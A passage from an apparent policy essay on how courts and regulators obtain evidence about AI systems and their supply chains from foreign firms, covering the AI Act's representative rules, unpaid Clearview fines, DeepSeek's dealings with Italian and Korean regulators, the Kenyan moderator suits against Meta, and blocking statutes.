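*The New York Times* spent $10.8 million on its generative AI litigation in 2024. The work included searching OpenAI's training data, and the publishers' lawyers reported that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased some of their results after more than 150 hours of searching. Few rejected job applicants could pay even a small fraction of what the litigation cost. In Germany, an applicant who wouldn't have got the job even without discrimination can receive at most three months' salary. For a job paying €4,000 a month, that is €12,000, and having an expert rerun the model might cost more. Collective claims like Mobley's spread the costs, but they need a lawyer willing to take the risk.

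Delay can make the evidence useless. Mobley waited 29 months for the order about HiredScore. CK won her ruling in 2019 and was still trying to have it enforced when the Court of Justice gave its judgment in 2025, by which time she presumably no longer cared about the phone contract. A vendor would have replaced its language model several times in those years, so a court order to rerun the old version might come too late unless someone had told the firms to keep it.

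When a lawsuit settles, it stops producing evidence. Anthropic's settlement with authors came a few months before a trial that would have made more documents and testimony public. Defendants have the strongest reason to settle when the remaining evidence is embarrassing, so the public record probably understates what the files contain.

That settlement did produce a useful public list of roughly 480,000 works, which authors could search to see whether theirs was covered. This is close to the yes-or-no lookup discussed earlier. The list showed what Anthropic had downloaded rather than what it had trained a model on. It also left out works that didn't qualify for payment, for example because nobody had registered the copyright in time, so an author whose book was missing couldn't conclude that Anthropic had never copied it.

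Much of what discovery produces never becomes public. Companies ask judges to seal documents, and sometimes they ask to seal more than they can justify. When Meta asked to seal passages about its use of LibGen, Judge Chhabria refused and wrote that the request was "designed to avoid negative publicity" rather than to protect business secrets. Less sceptical or busier judges may approve such requests, particularly if the other side doesn't object.

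Confidentiality orders also often limit the use of documents to the case in which they were disclosed. If Mobley's lawyers found proof that a feature penalised career gaps, an applicant suing a different employer might have to request the same documents again and pay another expert to read them. Judges could avoid some of this repetition by allowing the parties to share sealed evidence with regulators, which already have to protect trade secrets and could examine every employer that uses the feature.

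## Obtaining evidence from firms in other countries

A German court can order a Munich employer to produce its logs, but most of the other firms in the running example may be abroad. Suppose the vendor is in Texas, the developer in California and the annotation firm in Nairobi. To get a record that one of them would rather keep, a German or EU authority has to establish four things:

1. Its law applies to the firm.
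2. It can serve a demand on someone, at an address where the demand has legal effect.
3. The country that holds the record lets it leave.
4. The authority can punish a refusal.

Firms often comply even when one of these is doubtful, because they want customers in the country requesting the evidence. The cases below mostly involve firms that didn't value those customers enough to comply, or said they had none.

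### When the AI Act applies to a firm abroad

Article 2 of the AI Act covers the Texan vendor because it sells its tool in the EU, and the Californian developer if it offers its model there. It also covers firms that run a system elsewhere if the output is used in the EU. For example, the Act would apply to a parent company in Chicago that scored applicants for its Munich office and sent the office only the ranking. The Act's preamble limits this rule to output that the firm intended for use in the EU, so an authority may need documents it doesn't yet have to prove intent.

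A developer can also exclude the EU market. If it does so clearly, it isn't the model's provider there under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. If the Texan vendor builds the model into its tool and sells the tool in Munich anyway, the vendor counts as the provider of the model as well. It must then give the Commission documentation about how the model was trained, even though it never saw that training.

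### Representatives

Since August 2025, Article 54 of the AI Act has required developers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they offer a general-purpose model there. Article 22 will require the same of foreign vendors of recruitment tools from December 2027. The representative must keep the technical documentation for ten years and give it to the authorities on a reasoned request. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the authorities why.

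This partly solves the problem of getting records from another country, since a copy of the documentation is already in the EU. But the model's weights, the annotators' instructions and the internal emails can stay abroad. The Act doesn't make the representative pay the developer's fines. Developers of free and open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore have nobody in Europe to contact about a smaller Chinese model that anyone can download.

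South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also requires foreign firms to appoint a local representative, but only larger ones, such as those with more than a million daily users in the country. A firm that fails to do so faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for a large developer. The country's data protection law is stricter about who the representative can be. Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, explain that a foreign company with a Korean business unit must now name that unit, while the GDPR lets a company hire an outside firm. A subsidiary has staff, money and customers to lose, so it has more reason than an outside firm does to get an answer from head office.

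Regulators enforce these duties. In July 2026 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined the US company behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, partly for naming its EU representative late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI, criticita' protezione dati e minori*.

### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a US company, collects photos of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, mostly to police and other state agencies. European authorities started fining it in 2022.

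| Country | Decision | Penalty or order |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million, under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying |
| Austria | May 2023 | No fine; an order to erase the complainant's data and name a representative |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

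The EU fines against Clearview add up to nearly €96 million. The privacy group noyb reported in October 2025 that Clearview had not challenged them in court and was ignoring them. It also reported that the authorities had found no way to collect. American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines, and a company without European offices or bank accounts has nothing there to seize.

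The authorities can still put pressure on the people and organisations they can reach. The Dutch regulator warned companies that work with Clearview of "hefty fines", as Fortune (2024) reported. Sweden had already fined its police about €250,000 in 2021 for using the service. noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could face jail if they travelled to Europe. For the recruitment tool, a German regulator could similarly pursue the Munich employer, which can't ignore the regulator and can refuse to renew the vendor's contract.

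In Britain, Clearview did appeal, and in 2023 a tribunal cancelled its £7.5 million fine, holding that the Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction because Clearview served foreign governments. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*. The UK GDPR applies to a foreign firm if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The Upper Tribunal held that monitoring can be passive, so automatically collecting and sorting images for possible later use is enough, and that the law also covers a firm whose processing relates to monitoring by somebody else.

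That second holding could matter a great deal in supply chains. If a foreign firm sells profiles of British job seekers to a screening company, the law could apply to the seller because of what the screening company does with the profiles, even if the seller never monitors anyone itself.

Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour or that its processing relates to its clients' monitoring, and argues that work for foreign states falls outside the law in any case. The campaign group Privacy International replies that only governments can claim such protection. Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). By early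 December, four and a half years after the fine, the court had not published a judgment, and the parties had argued only about whether the Commissioner could impose the fine. If the Commissioner wins, the case goes back to the lower tribunal, which still has to decide whether Clearview broke the law.

Fines also go unpaid when a firm has offices in the regulator's country. Ireland supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the Irish data protection regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million. A court has to confirm each fine before the company owes it, and appeals take years. Unlike a regulator that fines a firm with no local presence, Ireland can expect to collect whatever the courts uphold. But courts don't uphold every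 fine. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI, and according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, it did so on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal alone.

### DeepSeek's reply to Italy

On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, wrote to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose chatbot had just become very popular. It asked which personal data the company collected, from which sources, for what purpose and on what legal basis. It also asked whether DeepSeek stored the data in China and what it used to train its models. The company had 20 days to answer (*The Italian Data Protection Authority requests information from Deepseek*, Garante, 2025).

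DeepSeek told the Garante the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and didn't plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR didn't apply to it. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) reports that the authority checked and found the app gone from the stores, but the website still worked in Italy and people who had already registered could log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy, which is enough for the GDPR to apply. It ordered the company to stop processing their data immediately, and listed the failure to cooperate and the lack of an EU representative among the breaches.

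The Garante blocked DeepSeek quickly and could punish the firm if it ignored the block, but it got no answers about the training data. Excluding a firm for refusing to provide evidence protects future users, but it usually leaves the authority with less leverage to get that evidence.

Christakis and Raj found that the order was still in force a year later. By then, DeepSeek had rewritten its privacy policy for European users and appointed a representative in Vienna. It appointed the representative on 28 May 2025, one week after the Greek authority ordered it to and four months after Italy pointed out that it had none. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators get faster results from narrow demands with a yes-or-no answer than from broad investigations. Berlin's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app in Germany, but its notices weren't binding and the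 app stayed.

As in Italy, DeepSeek had no representative in South Korea, so the regulator contacted it by email. Within days the company admitted that it had not taken Korean law into account. It suspended downloads on 15 February 2025, appointed a local representative that month, stopped sending users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, and resumed service on 28 April. Christakis and Raj attribute the different outcome partly to the Korean regulator's leverage, because it had previously ordered a company to destroy an AI model built on unlawfully obtained data. DeepSeek may also have valued the Korean market more than the Italian one. Another possible explanation is that it couldn't answer every regulator, since it reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and a dozen regulators writing to it. One company's behaviour isn't enough to show which of these factors mattered most.

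In April 2026 another Italian regulator closed an investigation into DeepSeek after the company promised permanent warnings in Italian that its chatbot can make things up, and investment in reducing the problem (Italian Competition Authority, 2026). This deal is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's claim that it wasn't in the Italian market. The competition authority made no finding of infringement, and warnings cost very little, whereas the Garante had asked about training data and servers in China. A firm may well make inexpensive changes for one regulator while withholding valuable information from another.

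### The Kenyan moderators and Meta

Annotation firms are the hardest part of the supply chain to get evidence about, and two Kenyan lawsuits show why. The lawsuits concern content moderation (checking users' posts), but firms organise data labelling in much the same way, sometimes through the same contractors. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that OpenAI's contracts with the outsourcing company Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour for labelling disturbing text, while the Kenyan workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour.

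Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, alleging exploitation, inadequate mental health support and retaliation for trying to form a union. Meta replied that it had no presence in Kenya and had never employed him. On paper this was true, because his contract was with Sama. But Sama worked to Meta's specifications, so suing Sama alone would have left out the company that decided what moderators had to watch and how accurate they had to be. In February 2023 a judge kept Meta in the case.

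Sama was meanwhile giving up content moderation, and Meta moved the work to another contractor, Majorel. In March 2023 a group of moderators that grew to more than 180 sued all three companies, alleging unlawful dismissal and blacklisting. In June a judge provisionally treated Meta as the main employer, because the moderators had worked on its systems and to its performance targets. Settlement talks failed that autumn. In September 2024, 28 months after Motaung sued, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta had to face both cases. The labour court still had to hear the claims themselves.

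Under the judge's approach, a court in the running example could treat the developer as responsible for how the annotators worked if the developer supplied their software, set their targets and approved the instruction about career gaps. But the worker needs evidence of that control, which is in the contract between the two companies and in the developer's systems. Annotators who have signed confidentiality agreements may be afraid to describe what they saw on their screens.

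Countries that compete for outsourced work also have a reason to protect foreign clients. In late 2024 Kenyan senators were considering a bill that would have made the local contractor, not its foreign client, responsible for such claims, undoing much of what the moderators had won.

### When another country forbids the disclosure

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. The fine can reach 1 million yuan (about $140,000), or 5 million in serious cases, and the authorities can shut the business down. The law doesn't define "law enforcement body", so a cautious developer in Hangzhou would assume that the EU's AI Office is one. The developer could then lose its licence in China for giving the AI Office data that the EU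 could fine it for withholding.

Article 36 doesn't cover commercial partners, so the vendor could ask for the same test report under its contract, provided China's other rules on data exports allow it. A European authority could then demand the vendor's copy. This is a good argument for getting documents before a dispute arises.

Export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026 could add another obstacle. They would apply to 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or APIs, and it exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases. Sending a model's weights to Brussels for an evaluation could count as an export, though queries through an API presumably would not. The AI Office might therefore get only API access,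 the weakest kind, to a closed Chinese model, however broad its legal powers are.

The EU has a blocking rule too. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order isn't by itself a valid reason to send personal data out of the EU unless a treaty supports it. American judges often order disclosure despite such laws. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court told them to weigh factors such as how important and specific the request is, whether the evidence is available elsewhere, and each country's interests. Judges tend to give a foreign law little weight if they find that it is rarely enforced.

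There are official routes for evidence, but most of them are for courts and private parties:

| Route | Who can use it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act representative | AI Office; national authorities | Mostly documentation, and only from firms that have appointed one |
| Hague Evidence Convention | Courts, in civil and commercial cases | Slow; countries may refuse broad requests for documents |
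| Section 1782 of the US Code, Title 28 | Foreign courts and parties to foreign cases | The judge may refuse; the evidence holder must be in the US court's district |
| Contract | The customer | Only what the parties agreed |

Under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, a court sends a letter of request to an official body in the other country, which passes it to a local court. China is a member, but it accepts requests for pre-trial disclosure only for documents that are listed in the letter and directly and closely connected to the case, so an applicant who doesn't know that the annotators' instructions exist can't request them this way.

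Section 1782 is much more useful when the developer is American. It lets a federal court order anyone in its district to produce evidence for a foreign case. The foreign case only has to be in reasonable contemplation, so the applicant from Munich could ask a court in California for the developer's bias tests before suing. She wouldn't have to show that a German court could have ordered the same disclosure.

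In the leading case, however, the request failed. In 2004 the chipmaker AMD wanted Intel's documents for a complaint to the European Commission, and the US Supreme Court ruled that the law allowed a court to order Intel to provide them. But the Commission had told the Supreme Court that it didn't want the help, partly because companies might use the American procedure to get around its own rules on access to files. The judge who finally decided the request refused it. A European regulator that does want American evidence should say so clearly and early.

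### Trade threats and pre-emption

The EU's ability to punish an American developer also depends on what the United States might do in return. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules or fines his administration believed discriminated against American companies. In a joint statement that August, the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had overseen digital policy, from entering the country.

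These threats were mainly about rules on online platforms and competition, and there is no proof that they have changed any decision under the AI Act. The Commission has still sent formal requests to American developers, though imposing a large fine would be a harder test of its willingness to act under this pressure.

Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, could reduce the evidence available inside the United States, including reports that foreign regulators can read online. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump tried another way, through an executive order. The order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, tied some broadband funding to whether a state had such laws, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and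 disclosure standard that would replace state standards. It targeted laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment. xAI also makes a First Amendment argument against California.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. California's SB 53 and AB 2013 were still in force in early December 2026. A federal standard that required as much as the states do could be an improvement, since a developer would file one report instead of several, but the order's supporters mostly want it to require less.

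### Do strict demands drive firms away?

Companies often warn that they will leave a market, and sometimes they delay products there. In 2023, Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU about two months later than in most other countries, and Meta's social network Threads arrived there five months late. In 2024, Meta withheld a model that could process images from the EU, blaming unpredictable European regulation. OpenAI's chief executive said in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days, and OpenAI has since opened several European offices.

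The evidence suggests that large American firms delay products or withhold features more often than they leave a market. Most of these disputes, however, were about privacy or competition law rather than documentation. Small vendors are harder to judge, because few people notice when an American start-up decides not to sell a product in Europe.

DeepSeek is the strongest evidence against relying on access to the European market to make foreign firms comply. Christakis and Raj report that its market share stayed low in North America and Europe, while downloads of its models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in nine months. Downloads aren't a count of users, and sanctions, price and pre-installed apps explain much of DeepSeek's growth in countries such as Russia and Ethiopia. But the downloads show that a developer can do very well without European customers, and a fine that depends on a firm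 wanting access to that market has little effect on such a developer.

A developer with one serious incident may have to file different forms in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany, each with its own deadline. This takes staff time away from investigating the incident, which is a good reason for regulators to agree on a common form, but not to ask fewer questions.

### Exclusion, and inspection under threat of it

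In October 2026 the US government ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek, and Qué!'s *DeepSeek sufre el veto de EEUU* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's API. Including those products is a sensible way to stop a banned supplier's models from being sold under another name. But an agency can comply only if it has provenance records showing which model each of its products uses. Authorities have trouble getting these records, and the Cursor case showed how easily a vendor can leave out which model it uses.

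Threatening to exclude foreign companies from a market can produce evidence. For more than a decade, China refused to let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law to ban trading in the companies' shares if the refusal continued for three years. China signed an agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. They reviewed eight audits at two firms and found serious deficiencies in seven. The threat worked because the companies badly needed American investors, the deadline was fixed, and the Chinese authorities could take part in arranging the inspections. A developer like DeepSeek probably doesn't need the EU market as badly, which would weaken an EU demand for evidence.

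Friendly countries can also save work by sharing inspections. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer serves the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. A similar program for AI could let one team examine a developer in California for several governments. The developer would expose its weights only once, and smaller countries would get access they couldn't get alone. The governments would first have to agree on what to test, and any mistakes the team made would affect all of them.

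The AI Act already allows some mutual recognition. Under Article 39, assessment bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU can certify high-risk systems. This doesn't help with the recruitment tool, because its vendor may assess itself. Mutual recognition also becomes less reliable if it covers weak audits. If the EU had to accept New York City's bias audits, for instance, a German employer could receive a valid certificate that doesn't cover career gaps.

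Countries can more easily agree on common reporting formats. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a voluntary reporting framework for developers that grew out of the G7's work on AI. In 2025 it proposed 29 standard criteria for describing AI incidents. If every country used the same fields, a regulator in Seoul could see that an incident reported in California involved a model South Korean companies use. Developers could still give false answers, so regulators would have to compare them and ask why a developer told one country more than another.

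### Due diligence down to the annotators

Most of these remedies target developers and vendors. Due diligence rules instead make a company look into its own suppliers, including ones its home regulators can't reach. The OECD's guidance, which it adapted to AI in 2026, has six steps: adopt a policy, identify harms in the company's operations and supply chain, prevent or reduce them, track the results, report on them, and help remedy any harm the company caused or contributed to. A developer that followed it would have to ask the Nairobi firm what it pays annotators and what it instructs them to prefer. The guidance is voluntary. Workers can complain to a national contact point, a government office that offers mediation but can't order anyone to produce documents.

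The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive was supposed to make similar steps compulsory for large companies. The 2024 version would eventually have covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. In February 2026 the EU raised these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, and postponed the start to July 2029. The directive covers foreign companies only if their turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. The amendment also removed the common European right to sue for damages, leaving this to national law, and limited how much companies can ask of smaller suppliers.

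American pressure may have contributed, since the EU had promised in the August 2025 joint statement to keep the directive from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. But the Commission had already proposed most of the cuts in February 2025, and European businesses had also lobbied for them.

Meta is large enough to remain covered, so its duty to look for abuses at its contractors could benefit a moderator in Nairobi from 2029. A typical recruitment vendor is far too small to be covered, and so are many developers. The limit on questions to suppliers is also awkward for annotation work, because a company must first try to get the information some other way if the supplier has fewer than 5,000 employees. An annotation firm's instructions are rarely available anywhere else, so a developer could justify asking the firm for them directly.
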